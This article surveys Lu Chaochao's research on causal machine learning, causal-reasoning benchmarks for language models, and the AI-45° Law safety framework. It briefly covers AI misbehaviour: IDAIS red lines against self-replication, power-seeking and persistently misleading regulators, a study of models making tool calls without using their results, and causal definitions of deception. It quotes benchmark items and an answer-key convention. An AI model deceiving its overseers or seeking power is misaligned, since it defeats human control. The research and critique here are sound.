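# Lu Chaochao: causality, trustworthy AI and the AI-45° Law

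## Who is Lu Chaochao, and what does causality add to machine learning?

Lu Chaochao (陆超超) is a machine-learning researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in China. Lu trained in causal machine learning, which tries to model what causes what, while most machine learning models only what tends to occur together. People outside that field mostly know Lu as the second of four authors on "Towards AI-45° Law", a December 2024 paper that argues that AI safety and AI capability should advance together.

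Lu took a first degree in software engineering at Nanjing University, then an MPhil at the Chinese University of Hong Kong under Xiaoou Tang, founder of the computer-vision company SenseTime. In 2014 Lu and Tang presented GaussianFace, a statistical method for deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Lu then took a doctorate at Cambridge, in a joint programme with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. SCAI's *Chaochao LU* (2025), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI, lists Zoubin Ghahramani and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato as co-supervisors and Carl Edward Rasmussen as adviser in Cambridge, with Bernhard Schölkopf and Michael Hirsch as joint supervisors in Tübingen. Schölkopf is among the best-known researchers on causality in machine learning and co-wrote all three papers discussed in this section. The same biography gives Lu's title in Shanghai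 as "Lead of Safe AI".

### Pearl's ladder of causation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about the world into three kinds, which he calls the ladder of causation. Questions of association, on the lowest rung, are about how likely y is among the cases where x happens to hold, written P(y | x). Questions of intervention, on the middle rung, are about how likely y is if somebody sets x, written P(y | do(x)). Counterfactual questions, on the top rung, are about what would have followed if x had been different, given that x happened and y followed.

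In *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018), Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato explain the gap between the first two rungs with a classic medical puzzle. Doctors have two treatments for kidney stones, a and b, and mostly give a to patients with large stones, which are harder to cure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 patients have large stones and 500 have small ones. Treatment a goes to 400 of the first group and 100 of the second, and everyone else gets b. Treatment a cures 75% of large stones and 95% of small ones, while b cures 65% and 85%. Treatment a is better for both sizes of stone, yet the hospital's records show a 79% recovery rate for a and 81% for b, because a was used on more of the hard cases.

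Stone size is a confounder here, that is, a common cause of two variables (treatment and recovery), which can make them move together even when neither affects the other. To get from the records to the effect of the treatment, one takes the recovery rate within each size group and weights it by that group's share of all patients:

P(R = 1 | do(T = a)) = Σ_z P(R = 1 | T = a, Z = z) P(Z = z)

R is recovery, T is the treatment and Z is the stone size. With the numbers above, the formula gives recovery rates of 85% for a and 75% for b, which reverses the ranking. A randomized trial would reach the same result without the formula, because a coin toss would assign treatments regardless of stone size.

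Neither percentage can be used to answer the counterfactual question about one particular patient who got b and did not recover. That requires a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that each give one variable's value from its direct causes and from chance. Each equation has the form Y = f(X, U), where X stands for the direct causes and U for everything the model leaves out. The chance term U matters because it belongs to the individual case, and we can carry it over from what happened to what might have happened.

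On a personal homepage, under the heading "Towards Causal Machine Learning", Lu argues that most machine learning methods rely on statistics alone, which limits where they apply. Causal models hold up better when real-world data change, so causality should help with two hard open problems, generalization and explainability. Lu also expects causal reasoning to be an essential part of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.

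The kidney stone example gives a reason to believe the claim about changing data. If the hospital starts assigning treatments by coin toss, the recorded recovery rates change from 79% and 81% to about 85% and 75%. A model fitted to the old association is now wrong, though the effect of treatment a on a large stone is the same as before. The case for explainability is similar, because a model that contains the causes of an outcome can be used to work out what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Other parts of what people call trustworthy AI also concern what happens under a change. Robustness means that a prediction stays the same when the data shift, and fairness means that it stays the same when a person's protected attributes change.

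### Predicting from causes alone

Lu, Wu and colleagues give the fullest technical version of this argument in *Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a paper at the 2022 ICLR conference. Out-of-distribution generalization means performing well on data that differ systematically from the training data. The details below come from the first version of the paper, which they posted in 2021 as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*.

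Their opening example is a classifier of cows and camels. Most training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so the classifier learns the backgrounds and then fails on a cow at the beach. The training procedure has still worked as designed, because ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, looks for the model with the lowest average error over the pooled training data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that this procedure assumes the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, and that it exploits every correlation in the pool, whether or not it holds in new data.

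A real correlation can change from one data set to the next, as an example with three variables shows. Let Y equal a cause X₁ plus some noise, and let X₂ be an effect of Y, equal to Y plus more noise. The best weights for predicting Y from both X₁ and X₂ depend on how noisy the two steps are. If both noises have variance 1, the best weights are one half each. If X₂'s noise has variance 9 in the next data set, the best weights become 0.9 for X₁ and 0.1 for X₂. When Y is predicted from X₁ alone, the best weight stays at 1 however much the noise varies.

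Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, turns this into a training method. It uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras, to look for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is best in all of them. IRM's guarantee for unseen environments covers only linear models. Lu and colleagues designed a three-step method, iCaRL, to provide a guarantee for nonlinear models.

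The first step recovers hidden variables behind the images. It uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. In an ordinary variational autoencoder, many different sets of hidden numbers rebuild the images equally well, so each number may blend shape and colour. Lu and colleagues also give the network each training image's label and environment. They assume that, given the label and environment, the hidden variables follow a distribution from the general exponential family, a broad family that lets the variables depend on one another. They then prove that with unlimited data the network finds the true hidden variables, except for their order and a simple transformation of each.

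The second step finds the direct causes of the label by using the fact that two independent causes of the same effect become dependent once the effect is known. For example, a car may fail to start because of a dead battery or an empty tank, so among cars that fail to start, a healthy battery makes an empty tank more likely. The method tests every pair of hidden variables and keeps the pairs whose dependence grows once the label is known. This step works only if the label has at least two direct causes.

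In the third step, the method trains a classifier on the causes alone. Given an image from a new environment, it searches for the hidden values that best explain the image, discards those that are not causes, and uses the rest to classify the image.

The main test uses coloured digits. The experimenters label handwritten digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and digits from 5 to 9 as 1, then flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They then colour the images so that colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A classifier that uses only colour would score about 85% in training and 10% in the test, and ordinary training produces almost exactly those scores. A second data set applies the same method to pictures of clothing.

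| Accuracy (%) | Digits, training | Digits, test | Clothing, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85 | 10 | 22 |
| IRM | 59 | 63 | 55 |
| iCaRL | 71 | 69 | 74 |
| Ordinary training, colour removed | 72 | 71 | 75 |
| Best possible from shape | 75 | 75 | 75 |

iCaRL comes close to what ordinary training achieves when the experimenters take the colour out by hand. When the authors varied one of the hidden variables that the method had marked as a cause, the shape of the generated digit changed and its colour did not. On VLCS, a collection of real photographs from four sources, iCaRL reached 81.8%, against 77.4% for ordinary training and 78.7% for the best rival.

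The synthetic regression results are weaker than the paper suggests. When the inputs are the hidden variables themselves, or a linear mixture of them, ordinary training and IRM have a test error of 0.00 and iCaRL about 1.00, which the paper calls "comparable". When the mixture is nonlinear, iCaRL's error is 28, against 150 for IRM and 221 for ordinary training, which the paper describes as a very clear gain. But the target has a variance of 1, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. iCaRL therefore still fails in the nonlinear case, though much less badly than the other two methods.

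The proofs rest on stated assumptions. The process that turns hidden variables into images must be the same in every environment, and so must the relation between the label and its causes, or at least its average. No unobserved confounder may connect the hidden variables, the label, the images and the environment. The method builds on the "Agnostic Hypothesis", which the paper traces to two pieces Lu wrote in 2020. Researchers had disagreed over whether an image causes its label, since annotators look and then decide, or the label causes the image, since a writer thinks of a digit and then draws it. Lu's answer is that hidden factors cause both. The paper cites Plato's Forms as a forerunner, which is a stretch, but the hypothesis does explain why the method looks for causes among hidden variables rather than pixels.

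### Learning from other people's decisions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions bring the most reward, usually by trying them out. A hospital cannot let a program experiment on patients, so the program has to learn from records of what doctors did, and those records are full of confounders like stone size. The 2018 paper by Lu and colleagues deals with the harder case where the confounder wasn't recorded.

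Their method first fits a model to sequences of observations, actions and rewards, with a hidden state z that changes over time and a hidden confounder u that stays fixed throughout an episode (a patient's socio-economic status, say). It then computes the reward for an action a as

p(r | z, do(a)) = ∫ p(r | z, a, u) p(u) du

which is the kidney-stone sum again, with u in the place of stone size. A conventional method would use p(r | z, a), and so credit the action with whatever the confounder did. Finally the program practises inside the fitted model, with the corrected rewards.

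The authors tested this on Pendulum, a simulated control task. They altered it so that a hidden factor with two values, standing for rich and poor, influenced both the choice of action and the reward. Two conventional versions of the algorithm chose the worse kind of action more than half the time. The corrected version was much more likely to choose the better kind and earned a higher average reward over 100 test episodes. However, the authors designed this benchmark themselves, using the kind of confounder their model allows for, and they concede that autoencoders are not generally guaranteed to find the true confounder. *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (2022) later offered two further corrections, but lists as a limitation that both assume the causal graph is known.

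In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020) use counterfactuals, the top rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, to deal with scarce data. Each patient has only a few records, and each record shows only the result of the treatment given, so they generate the missing results. They assume that the next state depends on the current state, the action and chance, S′ = f(S, A, U), and follow Pearl's three-step method. As an invented example, suppose the next state is the current one plus twice the dose plus U. A patient at 10 gets a dose of 1 and moves to 13, so U must have been 1. With a dose of 2 and the same U, the patient would have reached 15. According to the survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an ordinary simulator relies on a fixed distribution for U and does not use what the record reveals about this patient.

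In practice nobody knows f, so neural networks have to estimate it. The paper proves that the counterfactual answer is still unique if the outcome always rises (or always falls) with U and U is independent of the state and the action. In effect, a patient who did better than 70% of similar patients on one dose would also have done better than 70% of them on another. On CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task, programs that learned from both real and generated data scored higher than seven alternatives at every data size, and their lead was largest with the least data.

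The authors also used records of 15,656 intensive-care patients with sepsis, and the learned treatment policy had a higher estimated value than the physicians' own. They admit that they cannot verify its true effect without a real-world experiment. The result also calls for caution because the method assumes that chance and action are independent, which is false if a doctor bases treatment on something missing from the 46 recorded variables. The 2018 paper set out to remove this kind of confounding.

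### Limits of the argument

Since these papers, Lu has moved on to language models, including tests of whether they can reason about cause and effect. Researchers have also had years to test how well the argument that causality makes models more robust holds up.

Demonstrations of causal learning tend to start with the causes already known. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a simplified version of the coloured digits. A model that uses only shape stays near 85% accuracy however misleading the colour is, while an ordinarily trained model drops to 14% once colour agrees with the label 98% of the time in training. But the experimenters restricted the first model to shape. Learning from data to rely on shape is the hard part, and it depends on how much the training environments differ. If colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training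 environments, it would have been as stable as shape and a better predictor, so a method that looks for stability would be expected to choose it.

iCaRL's proof also depends on this variety. If k numbers describe the distribution of the hidden variables, the theorem requires at least k + 1 distinct combinations of label and environment. The coloured-digits experiment used ten hidden variables, each described by at least two numbers, so the theorem requires at least 21 combinations. The experiment had four, from two labels and two training environments. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not cover the good result on coloured digits, which is an experimental finding.

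Nastl and Hardt reported in 2024 that models restricted to causal features did consistently worse in new environments than models given every feature. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues re-examined the data in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025). They found that many of the supposedly causal features, such as race and place of birth in a data set on income, had some of the least stable relations to the outcome, while many non-causal features hardly shifted at all. Either the features were mislabelled or something unmeasured was interfering. In a small simulation, the model using all features did better when the non-causal features kept their relation to the target, and the causal model did better when that relation reversed. This result is consistent with the theory but limits its practical use. Predicting from causes is sound advice for someone who knows the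 causes and expects the other correlations to break, but often one knows neither. Effects can also be useful for prediction, as symptoms are in diagnosing an illness.

On standard benchmarks, methods that enforce invariance have mostly not beaten ordinary training by much, and some do worse. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares ordinary training with IRM and two other invariance methods, CORAL and Fishr, using the same mid-sized network. It gives these averages over four image collections from DomainBed, the usual test suite: 59.8% for ordinary training, 52.2% for IRM, 58.1% for CORAL and 60.8% for Fishr. CORAL trails ordinary training here, although *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) calls it the strongest method of its kind. That paper also reports that simply combining many trained models outperforms ordinary training. *Generative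 Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for the weak results of invariance methods, proving that removing whatever differs between environments can raise the error even on the training environments, because it also removes useful information.

Newer causal methods do better under some conditions. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports gains of two to four percentage points over rival methods on three DomainBed collections when the underlying image network is frozen. The advantage disappeared when the whole network was trained in a check on one held-out domain, where the causal method scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for IRM.

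That result may overstate how well ordinary training works. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites evidence that large models often score well on such tests because their training data already contained similar images, so the tests were not out of distribution for them. Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives the example of one model with a 30% error rate in every environment and another with no errors in half the environments and a 50% error rate in the rest. Ordinary training picks the second because its average error is lower, but a hospital in the half with 50% error would be better off with the first.

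Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would leave a gap between robustness and safety, because they all take as given a label or reward that somebody supplies. The do-operator corrects a program's estimate of how its actions affect the reward, but it has no bearing on whether the reward is a good one. Suppose a hospital wants healthy patients but rewards early discharge. A program with an accurate model of every drug's effects will be better at discharging patients early than one that confuses correlation with cause. The AI-45° paper models its Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI on Pearl's ladder, so it needs a further argument about goals, which Lu's earlier results do not provide.

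## Can language models reason about cause and effect?

Language models learn to predict text, and much of that text is about causes. A model can therefore answer a causal question correctly because the answer appeared in its training text, without any reasoning. Since 2024 Lu's group in Shanghai has published a series of tests intended to distinguish recall from reasoning. Lu is the last-named author of every paper in this section, but each paper's conclusions belong to all its authors.

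*Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) includes a question that shows the difficulty. In an imaginary world, how much people exercise affects their fitness and their risk of chronic disease, and there are no other factors or causal relationships. The chance of excellent fitness is 0.2598 for people who exercise little and 0.5314 for people who exercise a lot. If people switched to exercising little, would excellent fitness become more likely, and by how much?

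The first step is to check whether exercise and fitness have a common cause. They don't, so the recorded chances are also the chances that would follow from an intervention. The effect is then 0.2598 − 0.5314 = −0.2716, and the answer is no. But a person could also answer no from general knowledge about health, without using the numbers. If the two numbers were swapped, the correct answer would become "yes, by 0.2716", but a model that relied on memory would still answer no.

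In these tests, causal reasoning means deriving the answer from the stated causes and probabilities, even when they contradict common knowledge. This is a limited sense of the term because the question supplies the causal graph, which a scientist usually has to find.

### The 2024 benchmarks

The exercise question comes from CaLM, the benchmark introduced in the 2024 paper. CaLM has 126,334 questions in English and Chinese, and the researchers wrote or generated all but 13,567 of them. The questions cover the three rungs of Pearl's ladder, plus a rung below them for causal discovery (finding out what causes what). Some use everyday language and some require exact calculation. Others replace the variables with letters ("A causes B, B causes D") so that remembered facts don't help. The researchers tested 28 models with nine styles of prompt, using almost 39 million queries in total.

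GPT-4 was the strongest model on most tasks, with very uneven results:

| Task | GPT-4, average over prompts (%) | GPT-4, shown worked examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Find a variable's causes in a graph of letters | 92 | 95 |
| Everyday "what if" questions | 77 | 83 |
| Average effect of a treatment | 55 | 93 |
| Effect on those who received the treatment | 41 | 90 |
| Chance that an outcome needed the treatment | 15 | 50 |

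CaLM concludes that models do worse on higher rungs of the causal ladder. The table only partly supports this. GPT-4 did better on everyday "what if" questions, which are counterfactuals and so on the top rung, than on correlation questions (59%), which are on the bottom rung. Whether a question requires calculating with probabilities seems to matter at least as much as its rung. Worked examples raised some scores by nearly 50 points, so the averages are low partly because GPT-4 had not been shown the method.

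Other findings point to shallow reasoning. Of the 28 models, 26 sometimes gave the same answer to every question in a task. When the experimenters challenged an answer, models more often abandoned a correct one than fixed a wrong one. On the harder rungs, models did better on public questions than on newly written ones. They may have seen the public questions in training, or those questions may have been easier.

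Two smaller benchmarks followed in the same year. *CLEAR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 20 tasks about causal graphs and found that they had a "preliminary understanding". *CELLO* (Meiqi Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 14,094 causal questions about people and objects in images. Models that handle both images and text struggled with these questions, but did considerably better when a prompt led them through the causal steps. All these scores are now out of date, since the models tested are several generations old.

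### Separating meaning from wording

A benchmark score counts right answers but doesn't show how the model reached them. *Beyond Surface Structure* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model can be sensitive to wording and still use meaning, so both need to be measured. Many researchers had concluded that models only match surface patterns, because models often fail when the characters in a problem are renamed or its parts are reordered.

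They start from questions that a model has answered correctly, and make two altered versions of each. For "What is 50 times 20?", the first version blanks out the 50, which destroys the meaning. The second blanks out the word "is", which leaves the answer at 1,000. The score is a difference between two rates:

score = P(answer changes | meaning and wording altered) − P(answer changes | only wording altered)

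If a model changes its answer in 90% of cases when the meaning changes and in 20% when only the wording changes, its score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The subtraction is necessary because changing a sentence's meaning also changes its words, so the first rate includes both effects. The result is approximate because the two edited versions never differ from the original in exactly the same words.

The study tested 12 models on five tasks, from multiplication to common sense. Most scores were positive, compared with zero for a model with random weights. More accurate models tended to score higher. The GPT and Claude models depended more on meaning than on wording. Llama models were more sensitive to wording, though larger ones were less so.

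The most useful experiment shows that a language model can stay accurate while relying less on meaning. Researchers trained Llama-3 to recognize toxic comments, using data in which mentions of a social identity were correlated with toxicity to varying degrees. As the correlation grew stronger, accuracy stayed high on comments that fitted the pattern, but the score for reliance on meaning fell. This is the same problem as in the example of the cow on the beach, but with text.

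A high score still doesn't establish understanding. A lookup table of all two-digit products would get a perfect score on the multiplication task, because its answers depend only on the numbers. The method shows which parts of a question an answer depends on, but not how the model gets from those parts to the answer. The setup of the rephrased tasks is also somewhat awkward, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the 12 models tested, rewrote the questions and checked the results.

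### Training a model on causal questions

In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) tested whether models that are poor at causal calculation can learn it. They tried to teach it to a model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used post-training, which is further training meant to shape a model's behaviour or skills after it has learned to predict text.

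Their data set, CauGym (CausalGym in the published abstract), is synthetic. A program generates random structural causal models with ten variables each, samples from them to get probabilities, and fills in templates to make questions with solutions. In some models the variables have sensible labels, in some they are real words in absurd relations (talent affects the weather), and in others they are nonsense words. The questions cover seven quantities. One is the average treatment effect, as in the exercise question. Others include the part of an effect that runs through an intermediate variable, the part that doesn't, and the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its cause.

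The model began at 27.2% on a reduced version of CaLM that contains only these calculations. A short warm-up on worked solutions brought it to 51.0%, and the authors then compared five methods from that starting point:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate correct worked solutions, reached 70.2%.
- DPO, which trains on pairs of a good and a bad solution, reached 52.4%.
- KTO, which uses solutions individually marked as good or bad, reached 57.4%.
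- PPO, in which the model writes its own solutions and earns a reward for a correct final answer in the right format, reached 92.1%. A second network estimates how much reward to expect, and the model learns from the difference.
- GRPO, which uses the same reward but compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same question, reached 93.5%.

With GRPO, if one attempt in four is right, the average reward is 0.25, so training makes the successful attempt more likely and the other three less likely, without giving the model the correct steps. The large gap between the last two methods and the rest suggests that practice with feedback teaches this skill better than imitation.

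OpenAI's o3 scored 55.4% on the same questions, DeepSeek-R1-0528 57.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.8%. All three date from the first half of 2025 and stronger models have since replaced them, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the best current systems would do. It was also uneven, because Chen, Chen and Lu made their training questions with the method used to build CaLM. Their model had therefore trained on 3,500 questions of the same type as the test, and o3 presumably had not.

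Some of what the GRPO model learned in training may have been the test's conventions. In the paper's example, the chance of a high "appearance" is 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when it is high. The question is whether, for cases with low congestion, high congestion would have made high appearance more likely. It would not, because the chance falls. But the answer key gives the answer as yes, with an effect of +0.3847, because its formula subtracts the high-congestion figure from the low-congestion one. A model can pick up this convention in training, but a model without that training has no way to know it. On questions about this quantity, called the effect on the treated, none of the untrained models scored above 32%, while the GRPO model scored 90%.

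Five altered tests address worries about memorization. Two paraphrase the questions, and one of those also removes the line that names the quantity to calculate. A third contains only questions with a confounder. A fourth adds two true but irrelevant facts. The fifth removes two necessary facts, so the model should answer that it lacks information.

| Accuracy (%) | PPO and GRPO, average | Supervised fine-tuning | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
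|---|---|---|---|
| Original CaLM questions | 93 | 70 | 57 |
| Paraphrased | 86 | 62 | 65 |
| Quantity not named | 90 | 40 | 38 |
| Confounder present | 84 | 54 | 41 |
| Useless facts added | 90 | 66 | – |
| Necessary facts missing | 82 | 54 | – |

The confounder test is the hardest to pass by imitation. One of its questions is how market demand affects stress when talent influences both. Low demand lowers the probability of low stress by 0.1099 among the untalented, who are 61.88% of the population, and by 0.1496 among the talented. Weighting each figure by its group's share, as with the kidney stones, gives an overall reduction of 0.1250. A model must infer from the graph that it needs this weighted average, and the reward-trained models usually did.

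These results rule out simple recall of phrases. But paraphrasing did narrow the gap, with DeepSeek-R1 gaining eight points and the reward-trained models losing seven. This fits the suspicion about conventions, because the paraphrased traffic question asks whether the chance would be *lower*, which makes "yes" the correct answer. Leaving the nonsense and absurd worlds out of training also reduced GRPO's score on questions that don't name the quantity to 53%. The graphs in the altered tests had at most eight variables, fewer than the ten in training.

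The skill transferred unevenly to other causal benchmarks. GRPO raised the model's score from 57.7% to 71.9% on CLadder, which also asks for calculations from stated probabilities. On CLEAR, the group's own test of causal graphs, the score rose only from 43.3% to 47.2%, below the 60.5% that GPT-4 had reached in 2024. On CausalProbe-E it barely changed, from 80.3% to 80.5%. The authors call this "impressive generalization", which is too generous. The model learned to choose and apply the right formula when given the graph and the numbers. That is a real achievement for a small model, and the authors say they did not intend the model as a general-purpose system for causal inference.

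### Does the evidence change the answer?

Causal methods can also serve to inspect a model, whatever it knows about causality. Some recent models answer questions about an image by asking for enlarged crops of it, and it is natural to assume that they then use what the crops contain. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested this by intervention. Whenever a model requested a crop, they returned a crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. These are the results on V*, a benchmark of small visual details:

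| Model | No crops (%) | Requested crops (%) | Wrong crops (%) | Ran out of requests with wrong crops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |

DeepEyes did just as well with the wrong crops, so it was making little use of the crops it requested. The bottom three models clearly did use them. They often detected that a crop was not the one they had requested and kept making requests until they reached the limit, which explains part of the collapse in their accuracy. Forcing an answer at that point restored some accuracy, but it stayed well below normal.

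A finer test replaces a single crop, keeps everything before it fixed, and measures the correct option's lead over the highest-scoring wrong one. For DeepEyes, a requested crop increased this lead by 0.41 on average and an irrelevant crop increased it by 0.36, so most of the apparent benefit came from requesting a crop rather than from its content. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the increases were 0.20 and 0.00, so the benefit came from the crop's content.

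Wang and colleagues then sorted each run by how the model had used its crops. They found "calling without looking" in 73% of DeepEyes's runs and 71% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. The label is a little unfair to Qwen, whose confidence in its answer was often already high before the first request, so no crop could have helped much. The share of runs with effective and well-timed use ranged from 8% (DeepEyes) to 45% (Mini-o3), and they report that most of the gain in accuracy came from these runs. That is partly true by definition, because a run only counts as effective if some crop moved the model towards the correct answer.

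They suspect, but have not tested, that the cause is training that rewards only the final answer, since a useful request and a pointless one then earn the same reward. GRPO worked very well on CauGym with the same kind of reward, but the answers there are four-decimal numbers, which are hard to get right through faulty reasoning, unlike multiple-choice answers. They also examined only open models and one tool, cropping, so the result may not carry over to closed models or other tools.

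### Self-consciousness defined by behaviour

In *From Imitation to Introspection*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied causal definitions to a more contested subject, self-consciousness. They define ten related concepts, including belief, intention, deception and knowing what one doesn't know, using structural causal games, which are structural causal models with added decisions and goals. For example, an agent believes a statement if the statement's truth would affect its decision and it acts as it would on observing that the statement is true. They adapted existing data sets to test ten models, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 26.5 points above the 50% expected from guessing. They conclude that models are in the "early stages of developing self-consciousness", which goes well beyond what they measured. Their data for intention, for instance, come from a benchmark on understanding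 what online shoppers want to buy, so a high score reflects an understanding of other people's intentions. Better data would not justify the conclusion either, because the definitions describe what a system does and leave open whether it experiences anything. A short program that replies "I do not know" whenever a number is missing from a sum would pass a test of knowing what it doesn't know, but hardly anyone would call it conscious.

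## What does the AI-45° Law claim, and does it hold up?

The AI-45° Law is the principle that AI safety and AI capability should improve at the same rate. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed it in July 2024 in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Xinmin Evening News* covered the speech the same day (郜, 叶 et al., 2024, *以共商促共享 以善治促善智*). Zhou showed a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Zhou argued that capability was growing exponentially while safety work such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) was fragmented and came too late, and blamed unequal investment in talent, computing power and organised research.

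Five months later, Yang, Lu, Yingchun Wang and Zhou (2024) developed the idea into a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law*. The law is Zhou's idea, but all four wrote the paper's argument for it. Lu also shared the laboratory's technical programme for the law at a Singapore conference in April 2025, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025).

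### The diagonal, the red lines and the yellow line

A system on the graph's diagonal is as safe as it is capable. Yang and colleagues think that current AI is well below the diagonal, and they call it "crippled AI". The law allows short-term deviations in either direction, but not long ones. A pure safety-first rule would not limit deviations above the diagonal, but Zhou argued that too much emphasis on safety would hold back development and industrial use.

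The paper adds two kinds of threshold. Its red lines come from a statement that scientists from China, the West and elsewhere issued in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). There are five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without human approval and help
- seek undue power
- give substantial help to people building weapons of mass destruction
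- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own
- persistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines

The yellow line is an early-warning threshold set before a red line. A model below the yellow line needs only basic testing, but one that crosses it needs stricter testing and safeguards.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had published a similar graph shortly before Zhou's speech, with dangerous capabilities on one axis and protective measures on the other. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on Zhou and two other senior researchers, points out the similarity and suggests that METR's graph may have influenced Zhou.

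### Does the angle mean anything?

Suppose a system scores 60 out of 100 for capability and 30 for safety, and a year later both scores have risen by 20, to 80 and 50. The system has moved at 45°, but it is still 30 points below the diagonal. Improving both at the same rate keeps a system on the diagonal only if it starts there. Yang and colleagues think current AI starts well below it, so equal improvement would preserve the imbalance they object to. To reach the diagonal, safety would need to improve faster than capability, which means a path steeper than 45°.

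The angle also depends on the units. If the safety scale ran to 10, the same year's progress would be 2 points of safety and 20 of capability, a slope of about 6°. Using percentages on both axes doesn't solve the problem. A filter that blocks 90% of attacks one year and 99% the next gains only 9 points but lets through a tenth as many attacks. And if capability grows exponentially, as on Zhou's graph, no percentage can keep up with it for long, because percentages stop at 100.

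This criticism may take the geometry too literally. Yang and colleagues present the law as a guiding principle and allow for deviations, so "45°" may just be a vivid way to say that safety must not fall behind. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on AI systems that act in places such as laboratories and power plants, adopts the law in this loose form. But even the loose form forbids capability or safety from outpacing the other for long, and without a common measure nobody can tell when that has happened.

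Lu and co-authors also use test scores to demonstrate the imbalance. The ICML slides for *Position: Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plot safety scores against capability scores, with both axes running from 0.5 to 0.9. The preprint of the same paper, *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reports that leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 score much higher on capability than on safety. But the size of that gap depends on how hard the tests are. Harder capability questions would lower the capability scores and move the same models closer to the 45° diagonal without making them safer.

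The red and yellow lines largely avoid this problem. A rule such as "if a model can help a novice make a pathogen, secure it and test it further before release" requires a test for one capability and a list of safeguards, but no common unit for capability and safety. This makes the lines the most usable part of the paper. The preprint blurs them somewhat by describing yellow lines as warnings that apply "when capability begins to outpace safety", which again requires a common unit.

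In a later interview with 范 and 江 (2026), *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, Zhou compared AI development to mountain climbing, where every step up must land on safe ground. This is stricter than the 45° Law, because a climber cannot make up for a bad foothold later.

### The Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI

The law sets a pace for improving safety but gives no method. For the method, Yang and colleagues propose the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI, which sorts safety methods into three layers and pairs each layer with a rung of Pearl's ladder of causation.

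| Layer | Pearl's rung | Examples of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate alignment | Association | Supervised fine-tuning, machine unlearning |
| Intervenable | Intervention | Learning from feedback, mechanistic interpretability |
| Reflectable | Counterfactual | Value reflection, world models |

The first layer includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model by imitation, and machine unlearning, which is meant to remove unwanted knowledge. In the second, training reinforces the answers that people or other models rate more highly, and researchers use mechanistic interpretability to find the internal computations behind a behaviour so that they can change them. The third includes value reflection, in which a model examines its own actions and keeps revising its understanding of human values, and a world model, which lets it predict the results of its actions.

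The paper also defines five levels of trustworthiness, based on what people rely on a system to do: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. A system at the lowest level only has to take in information correctly, while one at the highest has to work safely with people and other AI systems.

The essay on Chinese scientists contains the most detailed published criticism of this framework. Its author questions how methods are sorted into layers, because machine unlearning and learning from feedback are in different layers even though both often fine-tune a model to avoid bad behaviour. Some entries, such as mechanistic interpretability, are more research goals than working tools. The author concludes that the framework points to useful areas of research but offers no detailed plan for making AGI safe. The author also has some praise for it, and likens value reflection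 to Stuart Russell's proposal that AI systems should remain uncertain about what people want.

The laboratory's documents support the complaint about sorting. In the July 2024 speech, Zhou put training on human preferences in the first layer. The December paper moved learning from feedback to the second layer, and the 2025 preprint moved it back to the first. If the method's causal character determined its layer, the method should not have moved twice in 14 months.

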